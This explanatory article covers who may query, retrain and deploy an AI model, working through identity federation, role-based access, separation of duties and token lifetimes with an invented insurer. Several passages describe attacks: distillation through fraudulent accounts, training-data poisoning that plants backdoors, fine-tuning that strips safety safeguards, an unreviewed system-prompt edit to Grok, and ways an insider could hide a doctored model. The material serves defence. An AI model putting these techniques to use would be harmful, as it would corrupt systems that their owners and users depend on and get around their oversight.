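# Who may query, retrain and deploy an AI model: identity systems, separated permissions and audit

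## Identities, permissions and the three rights over a model

Access control for an AI model is how an organisation decides which people and programs may use the model, which may alter it, and which may put an altered version into service. Most of it is ordinary computer security, and its main ideas are decades older than today's models, but a model is an unusual thing to protect. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell what has changed by looking at them. Behaviour also depends on things that take a minute to edit: the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every query), a filter that blocks certain outputs, and the score above which a case goes to a human. In a draft outline on securing predictive AI, NIST (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that minor configuration changes could significantly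 alter how such a model behaves.

Three permissions cover most of what anyone can do to a model in service. The query right lets its holder send inputs to a deployed model and read its outputs. The retraining right lets its holder start a job that produces new weights or adapters (small sets of weights added to a model to adjust it without replacing it). This right also covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on narrower data. The deployment right lets its holder change which model, prompt, filter or setting an endpoint serves. An endpoint is the network address where a model receives queries and returns answers.

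### An invented insurer

The worked calculations use an invented insurer that runs a claims-triage model, which sorts incoming claims by how staff should handle them. Three applications send the model 200,000 queries a day. Four data scientists retrain it, two release engineers deploy it, and one platform administrator manages access by deciding which permissions each account holds.

The insurer makes 240 privileged model changes a year. A privileged model change is any change to weights, adapters, system prompts, filters, thresholds or routing (the rules that send each query to a particular model version) that alters what users of the endpoint receive. The 240 changes consist of 52 weekly retrainings and 188 changes to prompts, filters and thresholds.

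On average, there is a change every day and a half, and the applications send about 304,000 queries between changes (200,000 × 365 ÷ 240). A mistake that lasted only until the next change would affect about that many answers. Of the 240 changes, 188 (78 per cent) involve no training, so an insurer that guarded its training jobs closely but left the settings open to the whole team would be controlling little more than a fifth of its changes.

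### From training job to endpoint

In one of the 52 retrainings, a data scientist asks the training service on Monday to start a job on recently settled claims. The service accepts the request only if her account has the retraining right. The job then runs under a service account, a named identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. This account needs permission to read the claims data and write a file of new weights. *Identity and access management*, a white paper that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now keeps for historical reference, assigns separate identities to the notebook in which a data scientist writes code, the training job and the container that hosts the finished model. It separates the training job from the notebook because sharing one identity would give users more rights than they need.

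The new file goes into the model registry, a catalogue of model versions with their files, evaluations and approval status. A good registry also stores an artifact digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies the file's exact contents, so that anyone can later check that the file in service is the one the reviewers saw. Users see no change yet. On SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, the version stays at "Pending Approval" until someone approves or rejects it, according to AWS's *Update deployment information (Studio)*.

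According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, changing a model version's status from pending to approved starts its deployment in projects that use AWS's templates. Changing the status from approved to rejected makes the pipeline deploy the latest version that is still approved. Anyone who can edit this one catalogue field can therefore change what the endpoint serves, and so holds the deployment right. A search for permissions with "deploy" in the name could miss these people. At the insurer, only the two release engineers may edit the field.

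Once the version is live, the three applications send it claims and read the answers, which requires only the query right. Release engineers make the other 188 changes at this stage by editing a threshold or a prompt on the running endpoint, which changes the answers without a training job.

| Right | Where it acts | Holders at the insurer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The endpoint | Three applications | 200,000 queries a day |
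| Retraining | The start of a training job | Four data scientists | 52 retrainings a year that reach users |
| Deployment | The registry's approval status; the endpoint's settings | Two release engineers | All 240 changes a year |

Cloud companies divide the interfaces to a resource into the control plane, which is used to manage the resource, and the data plane, which is used to access it. Approving a model version or editing a prompt belongs to the control plane, and querying belongs to the data plane. Training jobs usually belong to the control plane, but some vendors accept them at the same address as queries, so it is worth checking each product.

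The control plane and the data plane can be quite independent. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* explains that, in Microsoft's cloud, data-plane requests go to an address specific to the customer's instance and can keep working while the management address is down. A safeguard on one plane may also not apply to the other. In Microsoft's example, a lock prevents users from deleting a database but not from deleting its data through queries. By the same logic, a lock on a model's configuration does not limit who can query the model.

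### Identity first, then permission

Every step on that route depends on two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives authorisations, which makes it, in the paper's words, "the unit of accountability". If the four data scientists share one account, the principal is the account, and the audit log (the protected record of who did what, when and with what authority) cannot show which of them started Monday's job.

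NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to a particular account. It defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, typically made by automatically evaluating the requester's attributes. NIST limits these definitions to natural persons, but the regular users of the insurer's endpoint are three programs, so Saltzer and Schroeder's wider term "principal" fits better.

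A user can pass authentication and still fail authorisation. For example, a data scientist who has logged in correctly should still be refused if she tries to approve her own model version. A model endpoint that answers anyone with a company login has authentication but hardly any authorisation.

Few organisations want each system to keep its own list of passwords, so they leave the first check to an identity provider, a system that establishes who a person or program is and issues signed statements saying so. When an employee logs in, the identity provider produces a short statement recording the login and often attributes such as the employee's department, and signs it with a private key. The model platform checks the signature with the matching public key and never handles the password. NIST calls the statement an assertion and the platform that depends on it the relying party. Software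 commonly passes the statement as a signed token, a compact string that a program can attach to a request. The statement also names its intended recipient, so a token meant for the payroll system cannot be used to access the claims model.

This arrangement, in which one system confirms identities to others under separate administration, is called federation, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) devote a volume to it. Federation helps a model owner mainly when people leave, because former employees tend to remain on a separate list of model users. AWS recommends it for human users because when a change in someone's employment is entered at the identity provider, it carries through to the machine-learning environment.

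Programs need credentials too, and many still use a static API key, a long-lived secret string that gives access to whoever holds it. A service can instead check an identity and then issue an access token, a credential that expires. Many tokens also work for anyone who presents them; NIST calls statements of this sort bearer assertions. But a token limits the exposure to perhaps an hour, while a forgotten key might work for years, and the token can be linked to an identity that somebody checked. Suppose the insurer's three applications shared one static key. All 200,000 daily queries would arrive under the same name, and if one application caused problems, the administrator could cut it off only by cutting off the other two. Workload identity federation lets a program obtain access tokens without storing any long-lived key, by exchanging a signed token from its own identity provider for a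 short-lived access token at another service.

The second check usually relies on role-based access control. The administrator attaches permissions to a role and assigns people or service accounts to it, instead of giving each person permissions separately. Microsoft's *The three permission systems everyone must understand* describes the common roles on Azure. A Reader can only view resources, a Contributor can deploy and modify them, and an Owner has full control, including the power to assign roles. A User Access Administrator can also assign roles. These resources include deployments of OpenAI's models, and a role assignment can cover a single resource or a whole subscription. So someone who was made a Contributor for a whole subscription to fix a storage problem may hold the deployment right over every model in it.

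The insurer's platform administrator has been granted none of the three rights, but she can assign roles that carry them, possibly to herself. An identity's effective permissions are everything it can bring about, including what its granted permissions let it obtain. Hers are therefore much wider than the permissions she has been granted.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Two old principles govern how to hand out these permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder included both, one in an early form, among eight design principles they offered because, as they admitted, nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

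Under least privilege, the simpler principle, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder add a second benefit, which matters to auditors. When misuse is suspected, fewer programs could have been responsible, so there are fewer to examine.

They called the other principle separation of privilege, and credited Roger Needham with seeing in 1973 that it applied to computers. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do weapon systems that fire only when two people each give the correct command.

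David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney came to a similar idea from bookkeeping. Their 1987 paper compared military with commercial security policy and argued that companies worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error. They defined separation of duty as dividing an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each. Buying something, for example, involves authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising payment. An employee who can do all four can order from a company that does not exist and then pay it. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule was that a person who may create or certify a procedure for changing data may not also run it on live data. For a model, this roughly means that whoever builds a version should not also put it into service. They accepted that two people who conspire can defeat the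 arrangement. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records an October 1987 meeting called in response to the paper.

Least privilege does not guarantee separation of duties, because the permissions people need depend on how the organisation has defined their jobs. Suppose the insurer replaced its six model staff with a single engineer who retrained the triage model every week and put each version live. It could follow least privilege by giving her only the permissions that job required, and she could still change the answers to 200,000 queries a day with nobody else involved. AWS's *Register a model version in the SageMaker AI model registry* describes a similar workflow, in which the data scientist or the operations team evaluates a version, approves it and then deploys it, with no step that requires a second person.

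The opposite failure, in which duties are separated but an account has too much access, can happen at least as easily. Suppose the insurer's data scientists still cannot deploy and its release engineers still cannot retrain, but whoever set up the training job's service account gave it read access to every customer record in the company, because working out which tables the job needed would have taken an afternoon. No one can put a new model into service alone, but a bug in a training script, or a thief with that account's credentials, can reach records that have nothing to do with claims triage.

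NIST's draft outline addresses this second failure. It advises organisations to consider unique, non-shared identities for training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run the deployed model) and monitoring agents, and to restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The outline does not include separation of duties, which is listed as AC-05 in NIST's general catalogue of security controls. This omission is weak evidence of neglect, because NIST calls its list incomplete and assumes that readers have already put in place its standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which include AC-05. However, those controls also include least privilege, and NIST still wrote AI-specific advice for it. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), NIST renamed the project in October 2026, when the outline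 was still the latest draft on the project's page. AWS's *MLOPS02-BP01 Establish ML roles and responsibilities* recommends both least privilege and separation of duties, but leaves each organisation to work out which duties to separate.

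## What each right lets its holder do, and why to separate them

Which duties are worth separating depends on how much harm a person could do with one right, and how much more with two. Recent evidence covers all three rights, but nearly all of it concerns large language models and some comes from companies with a stake in the result, so it applies only roughly to a claims-triage model.

### Querying: copying a model through its answers

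The query right doesn't let its holder change the model, but each answer reveals a little of what the model has learned. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a technique developers call distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor who does it without permission gets much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost, without access to the weights.

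In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look odd for a busy customer.

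The laboratories reached the models through commercial proxy services that resell access to them. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Each prompt looked ordinary on its own, but tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill, revealed the copying. An authorisation check would miss this pattern because it examines one request from one account at a time.

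The campaigns had grown by September, when Anthropic was reported to be blaming seven laboratories and attributing 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's summary of a news report, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The attackers used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new defences had reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Even a 99 per cent cut to the 16 million exchanges would leave 160,000, about as many as in DeepSeek's whole campaign.

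All these counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused laboratories and supports export controls on chips. It argues that the laboratories' copying strengthens the case for those controls. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations.

The insurer's endpoint handles 16 million queries every 80 days. Someone who controlled one of its three applications could copy the triage model without sending any extra queries, by saving the answers the application already receives. A model that returns a score or a category is also probably much easier to imitate than Claude. So a limit on query volume helps against outsiders but does little against an insider who already receives answers legitimately. The insurer has to limit the query right to a small number of identities and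 know what each of them stores.

### Retraining: changing behaviour that ordinary tests miss

The right to retrain gives its holder more power, and its misuse is harder to see. For example, the holder can poison the training data by adding examples that teach the model something its owner does not want. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

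Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran what was then the largest poisoning experiment. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document combined the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and random text. They trained 72 models in all, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean data. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

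An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attack with 100 documents failed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Needing only a fixed number of documents makes the attack far easier than earlier researchers had assumed. They thought an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic amount of text.

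Few organisations train a language model from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments in the same paper matter more to most model owners. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. The researchers found the same dependence in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

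The study has limits. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

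Someone with the retraining right can also remove safeguards directly. Microsoft (2026) did this to 15 openly available language models of between 7 and 20 billion parameters, with a training method that developers normally use to make models better behaved. The model writes several answers to a harmful request, a second model scores them, and training pushes the first model towards the answers that scored well. Microsoft had the second model give high scores to the answers that complied most fully. Training on one fairly mild prompt about fake news was enough to unalign all 15 models. In the one model for which Microsoft showed a breakdown, the safeguards weakened in every category of a benchmark of harmful requests, including those the training had not covered. Microsoft also warned that a model can lose safeguards without becoming less useful, so a test of ordinary performance may not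 reveal the change.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the person running the job means no harm. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that two models became substantially less safe after standard fine-tuning on a set of maths problems, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. The evidence on medical fine-tuning is mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports worse safety in three families of medical models and a consistent improvement in a fourth, UltraMedical. It concludes that developers should have to test safety as well as clinical performance.

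At the insurer, retraining might stop the model from sending every claim that mentions an injury for human review. If one claim in 200 mentions an injury and a weekly retraining removed this behaviour completely, the model would mishandle 1,000 claims a day, but its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. The data scientist who ran the retraining would be pleased with her accuracy figure, so someone else is better placed to look for the problem.

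### Deploying: the changes to Grok's prompt

Misuse of the deployment right takes effect immediately. The best-known example involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers users of the social network X when they tag it.

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to dozens of posts with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*). xAI said the next day that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that Wednesday so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The company called this an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI also admitted that the person responsible had circumvented its existing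 code review process for prompt changes.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, and to add checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt. It did not disclose who made the change or how they got past the review.

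The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. By May, the company had this recent warning and a review process, but someone could still edit the live prompt without going through the review. If an account can edit the prompt without review, the review process depends on the account's holder choosing to follow it.

xAI's statements are almost the only evidence here, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer a rogue employee to an official decision as the explanation. The promised remedies also differ in strength. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders object to a bad instruction once they can see it, which may be after it has reached users, and it works only if the published text matches the live text. Extra checks could stop the edit itself. There was a further problem of working out what the edit had caused. Grok also made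 comments questioning the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and when The Decoder reported on them, xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was responsible.

The insurer's applications send about 8,300 queries an hour, if traffic is even through the day. An unauthorised edit at 3:15 a.m. would have affected about 48,000 answers by the time staff arrived at nine.

### What two rights make possible

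Separating the retraining and deployment rights gives someone else a decent chance of noticing misuse. A data scientist with only the retraining right can build a doctored version of the model, but it stays in the registry until a release engineer approves it. A release engineer with only the deployment right cannot train a hidden behaviour into the weights. She can write a bad prompt, but colleagues can read it.

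Holding both rights removes much of that chance. Suppose the triage model refers 20,000 of its 200,000 daily claims to a human, and 1,000 of those come from a particular group of repair garages. A data scientist trains a version that never refers those garages' claims. If someone else deploys it, daily referrals drop to 19,000, and a release engineer may well ask why. If she can also deploy, she can lower the referral threshold slightly so that 1,000 other claims go to a human and the total returns to 20,000. She can also approve her own version, write its evaluation notes, and restore the old version a month later. The artifact digest would not reveal the change, since it only confirms that the file in service is the one she registered.

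Someone who holds both the query and deployment rights has a quicker option. She could raise the referral threshold, submit a claim of her own, and restore the threshold five minutes later. About 700 other claims would go through under the altered setting, too few to move any daily average, so nobody would notice unless someone read the log of setting changes. Separating the rights only partly prevents this, because anyone can file a claim with an insurer, and an application will then send it to the model. A release engineer without the query right could still have a friend file the claim while the threshold is raised.

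Someone with the query and retraining rights can save the live model's answers and use them to train a copy on the company's own machines. She can also check whether a backdoor still works after deployment. With all three rights, she can plant a backdoor, deploy it, use it and withdraw it, with no approvals on file except her own.

Outsiders with stolen credentials are a threat, as well as dishonest employees. *Becoming the trainer* is by Brett Hawkins of X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks on its clients' systems. The attacks it describes all start from stolen or leaked credentials, sometimes ones that a data scientist had left in a notebook. A thief gets whatever rights the victim holds. On SageMaker, the team replaced a registered model's files using only write access to the file storage and read-only access to the platform, so the rights need to be separated in the storage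 as well as in the registry. Some model file formats can also run code when a server loads them, so anyone who can write such a file may gain control of the machine behind the endpoint as well as of the model's answers.

A rough calculation illustrates how much separation helps. It assumes that each of the insurer's seven staff accounts (four data scientists, two release engineers and the platform administrator) has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others.

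- If all seven hold every right, one stolen account is enough to train a doctored model and put it into service. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 per cent.
- If the rights are separate, the thief needs a data scientist's account and a release engineer's. The chance of that is (1 − 0.98⁴) × (1 − 0.98²), or about 0.3 per cent. The administrator's account would also do, because she can assign roles, and it brings the total to about 2.3 per cent.

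Separation cuts the risk to less than a fifth, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the administrator's account. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and thefts are not fully independent, since one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues. But the main result, that the administrator's account becomes the weak point, does not depend much on the exact figure.

The calculation covers only new weights. For the 188 changes a year that involve no training, denying data scientists the deployment right does not stop a release engineer from making a bad edit, which was the problem in the Grok case. Those changes need a split within the deployment right, so that one person proposes each change and another approves it.

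### Four objections

Separating these rights takes only two people, so a small team can do it without the six the insurer has. Two engineers can both train models as long as neither can deploy her own work. The second person doesn't have to be a full-time engineer. If checking a change takes 20 minutes, 240 changes a year take 80 hours, or about two working weeks, and somebody in the claims department could do part of the checking. Finding a competent reviewer is harder, because a reviewer who does not understand an evaluation report will approve whatever arrives. A team of one cannot separate the rights. The best it can do is send its logs somewhere the engineer cannot edit them and have an outsider read them, which may catch misuse afterwards but will not prevent it.

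**Approval slows urgent fixes.** Suppose a broken threshold is sending serious claims to the wrong queue and the second approver is asleep. Each hour of waiting means another 8,300 answers from a faulty system. The quickest repair is often to restore the previous version or setting. Because someone has already approved it, the insurer can let one person restore it alone. A repair that needs something new has to wait for approval or go through an emergency route and be reviewed afterwards. But a dishonest or careless employee can use any emergency route to skip approval by calling a change urgent.

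Preventing one bad change that would have lasted until the next change avoids about 304,000 wrong answers, roughly as many as the model would give if 36 urgent fixes each waited an hour. This comparison treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which they are not, and an organisation whose model handles medical emergencies might reasonably conclude that the delays do more harm than the bad change.

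Two people who collude can defeat the separation of permissions, as Clark and Wilson conceded in 1987. At the insurer, eight pairs of a data scientist and a release engineer could put a doctored model into service. Collusion is still less likely than cheating alone, because a would-be cheat has to approach a colleague, who may report it, and the log will record both names if they go ahead. Separating permissions offers no good protection where a manager can order both people to go along.

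Collusion may not be the most likely failure. According to xAI, the person who changed Grok's prompt in May bypassed the reviewers, and so did not need to recruit one. A data scientist can also get a doctored model past an honest reviewer who is in a hurry. Separate accounts may not belong to separate people either, as in the distillation campaigns, where three laboratories were behind 24,000 accounts. If an insurer splits the rights between two accounts but the same engineer can log in to both, that engineer still holds all the rights.

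**The most serious of the four objections is that poisoned data can pass through a properly separated pipeline.** An attacker who plants documents where someone will later collect training data needs none of the three rights. The data scientist trains on the documents without knowing they are poisoned, the tests pass, and the release engineer reasonably approves the version.

Later training does not always clean such a model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used entirely clean data to turn each model into an agent, a program that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was ordinary-looking file paths, the backdoor in the largest model survived every later stage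 and worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it worked on 10.5 per cent.

The poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general benchmarks and never produced the malicious command on a standard set of clean prompts, so a reviewer would have had little evidence of the backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that capability tests on clean inputs show no sign of it.

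The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one worked, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. They also used much more poison than Souly and colleagues. The headline result needed 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about 100 million tokens, while Souly's 250 documents came to about 420,000. At Hu's lowest dose, about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked on the largest model, but only some of the time. However, the attack worked better on larger models, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards.

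The insurer retrains its model every week on settled claims, and claimants write much of the text in them. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned claims would plant a backdoor in a triage model. If a similar number were enough, they would equal about 0.1 per cent of one day's queries, and the people who wrote them would not have needed an account on any of the insurer's systems.

Separating the three rights does not defend against this. The insurer can restrict who may write to the training data, in effect a fourth right, but it cannot stop customers from describing their own accidents. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training, searching the finished model for backdoors, and possibly training it further on clean data. They call for more research on all such defences. Records of which data went into each version would at least limit the damage, because the insurer could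 work out which versions to withdraw once it found a poisoned batch.

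## Connecting endpoints to the identity provider

Separate rights offer little protection if an account keeps working after its owner has left. To prevent this, an organisation connects its model endpoints, training service and registry to the identity provider that already holds its staff accounts. People and programs need different connections because an application running unattended cannot type a password or confirm a login on a phone.

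### People: single sign-on and synchronised groups

With single sign-on, an employee logs in once, at the identity provider, and can then open other systems without a separate password for each. The administrator registers the model platform with the identity provider, sets the platform to accept logins signed by that provider, and turns off the platform's own password logins. If password logins stay on, anyone who still has an old password can bypass the identity provider.

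Single sign-on acts only at login. When an employee leaves, the identity provider blocks her next login, but her account on the model platform still exists, as do any open sessions and any API keys she created there. Identity providers can use a standard called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) to copy accounts and group memberships to other systems, which lets them deactivate her account on the platform without waiting for her to log in.

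SCIM also copies groups. At the insurer, the administrator would create one group for the four data scientists and another for the two release engineers, let SCIM copy both to the platform, and attach a role to each group there. A new data scientist who joins the first group would then get permission to retrain the model. OpenAI recommends assigning roles to groups rather than individuals, and applies the same permissions to its web dashboard as to requests from programs. On Azure, according to Microsoft, the administrator creates a security group in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, adds the members, and assigns the group a role on the resource they need. Anyone who can edit these groups can therefore grant rights over the model, including helpdesk staff who may not know the model exists.

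Old roles assigned directly to a person can undermine this set-up. On OpenAI's platform, a person's access is the union of all her roles, whether she holds them directly or through a group. Suppose somebody gave a data scientist the deployment role directly during an emergency in March and never removed it. In October, her groups in the identity provider would look right, but she could still deploy models in addition to what her groups allow. Only the platform's own list of role assignments would show this, so the administrator needs to check that list as well as the groups. OpenAI also recommends testing the result from an account that does not own the organisation, since an owner has every permission and would never be refused.

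### Programs: exchanging one token for another

For programs, the replacement for a static API key is workload identity federation, which Anthropic made generally available for Claude in June 2026, as it announced in Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Suppose one of the insurer's applications sends long claim letters to Claude for a summary before the triage model sorts them. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three things that an administrator has to set up:

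- An issuer, meaning an identity provider whose tokens Anthropic should accept. She enters the exact web address that the provider writes into its tokens, and Anthropic normally fetches the provider's public keys from there. If the provider is not reachable from the internet, she can upload the keys. Anthropic expects a separate issuer for each environment, such as production and testing.
- A service account for the application to act as. It has no password or email address, and nobody can log in to Anthropic's console with it.
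- A federation rule that connects the two. It lists the conditions a token must meet, the service account that a matching token may act as, what the resulting access token can do, and how long it can last.

The conditions refer to fields inside the token. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud* shows a decoded Google token. It contains the issuer, the intended recipient, the subject (a long number that identifies the program's Google account), that account's email address, the time of issue and an expiry time one hour later. OpenAI recommends matching the subject, because it is stable and unique, and adding the email address only to make the rule easier to read.

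At run time, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The system on which the application runs gives it a signed identity token, often in a file.
2. Anthropic's software library sends that token to Anthropic, along with the names of the rule and the service account.
3. Anthropic checks the signature, the expiry time and every condition in the named rule. It does not look for another rule that might fit.
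4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token, which the library attaches to each request.
5. The library tries to get a new access token 120 seconds before the old one expires. If that fails, it carries on with the old token, but a failure in the last 30 seconds raises an error.

The application therefore depends on two other services, its identity provider and Anthropic's token service. If one of them fails just as a refresh is due, the application can keep working through an outage of about 90 seconds (120 − 30). If the outage begins right after a refresh, an hour-long token keeps the application working for almost the full hour. Static keys do not have this weakness, which may be one reason engineers keep using them.

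Retries cause another common problem. Many identity tokens carry a unique number, and by default Anthropic accepts each number only once, so that a thief cannot reuse a token that the application has already exchanged. If an application restarts and presents the same token again, Anthropic refuses it. The error message reads "Authentication failed" whatever the cause, because a more helpful message would let an attacker work out the rules by trial and error. Anthropic's *WIF reference* says the reason appears in the authentication history, a page in the administrator's console, so an engineer who cannot open that page has to guess. Administrators can turn off the single-use check, but Anthropic treats this as a last resort because it removes the protection from every rule that relies on the same issuer.

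### How long an access token lasts

Anthropic gives each access token the lesser of two lifetimes, the rule's own limit and twice the time left on the identity token, but never less than 60 seconds. With a rule limit of *T* seconds and *R* seconds left on the identity token, the lifetime is

max(60, min(*T*, 2*R*)).

The administrator can set *T* anywhere from 60 seconds to 24 hours. It is 3,600 seconds by default, although the guided set-up in the console fills in 600. With a limit of 3,600 seconds:

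| Time left on the identity token | Twice that time | Access token lasts | Access token outlives the identity token by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 s | 7,200 s | 3,600 s | 0 s |
| 1,800 s | 3,600 s | 3,600 s | 1,800 s |
| 600 s | 1,200 s | 1,200 s | 600 s |
| 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | 40 s |

Under the doubling rule, an access token can outlive the identity token by as much as half the rule's limit, or 30 minutes with the default settings, although Anthropic describes the rule as a way to keep this margin small.

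By default, Anthropic rejects identity tokens with a total lifetime of more than an hour, so twice an identity token's remaining time can't exceed two hours. A rule with a 24-hour limit would therefore still produce tokens that last two hours at most, unless somebody also raised the maximum identity token lifetime for the issuer.

### How OpenAI's version differs

OpenAI's *workload identity federation* uses the same basic design under slightly different names. The administrator registers an identity provider and then writes a "service account mapping", which serves the same purpose as Anthropic's rule. The application names the provider and the service account it wants, and OpenAI issues a token only if exactly one active mapping matches. OpenAI ignores a slash at the end of the issuer's web address, but Anthropic compares the address character by character, so a missing slash makes every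 exchange fail.

OpenAI limits token lifetimes more strictly than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, an access token lasts at most an hour and expires no later than the identity token exchanged for it. An identity token with 600 seconds left yields at most 600 seconds of access at OpenAI, compared with 1,200 at Anthropic.

OpenAI does not accept federated tokens for its administrative interface, so an organisation that automates administrative work must keep at least one static admin key. Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* explains how a program can get administrative access through federation once a person has created the rule in the console. That removes the last static key, but the program can then change who has access, and anyone who can alter its code may be able to do the same.

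OpenAI also lets a program identify itself with a certificate instead of a token. OpenAI does not check during the exchange whether the certificate has been revoked, so an administrator who learns of a stolen certificate should disable the mapping rather than rely on revocation.

### How long a departed employee keeps access

Suppose the insurer's triage model runs on OpenAI's platform, and one of the insurer's release engineers resigns. The administrator removes her from the identity provider, but OpenAI advises allowing up to 30 minutes for role changes and group updates to take effect. She could still change the model's answers during that time, and the endpoint gives about 4,200 answers in 30 minutes.

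The delay before anyone updates the identity provider is often much longer. If she leaves at 5 p.m. on Friday and the personnel department records it at 9 a.m. on Monday, she keeps her access for 64 hours plus the final half hour. The insurer would gain far more by having her manager disable the account on Friday than by synchronising faster, which would hardly shorten the delay.

A user's own OpenAI API keys should stop working when they lose their project role, because OpenAI checks that the key's owner still has a project role with the necessary permissions. Anthropic archives a user's personal keys when an administrator removes them from the organisation, and does not restore the keys if the user returns.

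Credentials that belong to programs are harder to deal with. An application's service account stays active when an engineer leaves, because the application still needs it. Suppose the engineer copied the letter-summarising application's identity token just before she lost access, and the token was valid for an hour. If she exchanged it with Anthropic immediately, she would have 60 minutes of access under the default limit. If she waited until 30 minutes remained, she would still get a 60-minute access token, so she would keep access for 90 minutes after leaving. Waiting longer would not extend her access further. With ten minutes left, for example, she would get a 20-minute access token, for a total of 70 minutes.

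The worst case is therefore the identity token's lifetime plus half the rule's limit. Cutting the rule's limit to ten minutes would reduce the worst case only from 90 minutes to 65. Cutting the identity token's lifetime to ten minutes as well would reduce it to 15. At OpenAI, the worst case is the identity token's lifetime, which is 60 minutes here.

| What she took with her | Longest access after her removal from the identity provider |
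|---|---|
| Her own OpenAI login or key | About 30 minutes |
| A one-hour identity token, used at OpenAI | 60 minutes |
| A one-hour identity token, used at Anthropic | 90 minutes |
| A copy of an application's static key | Until somebody deletes the key |

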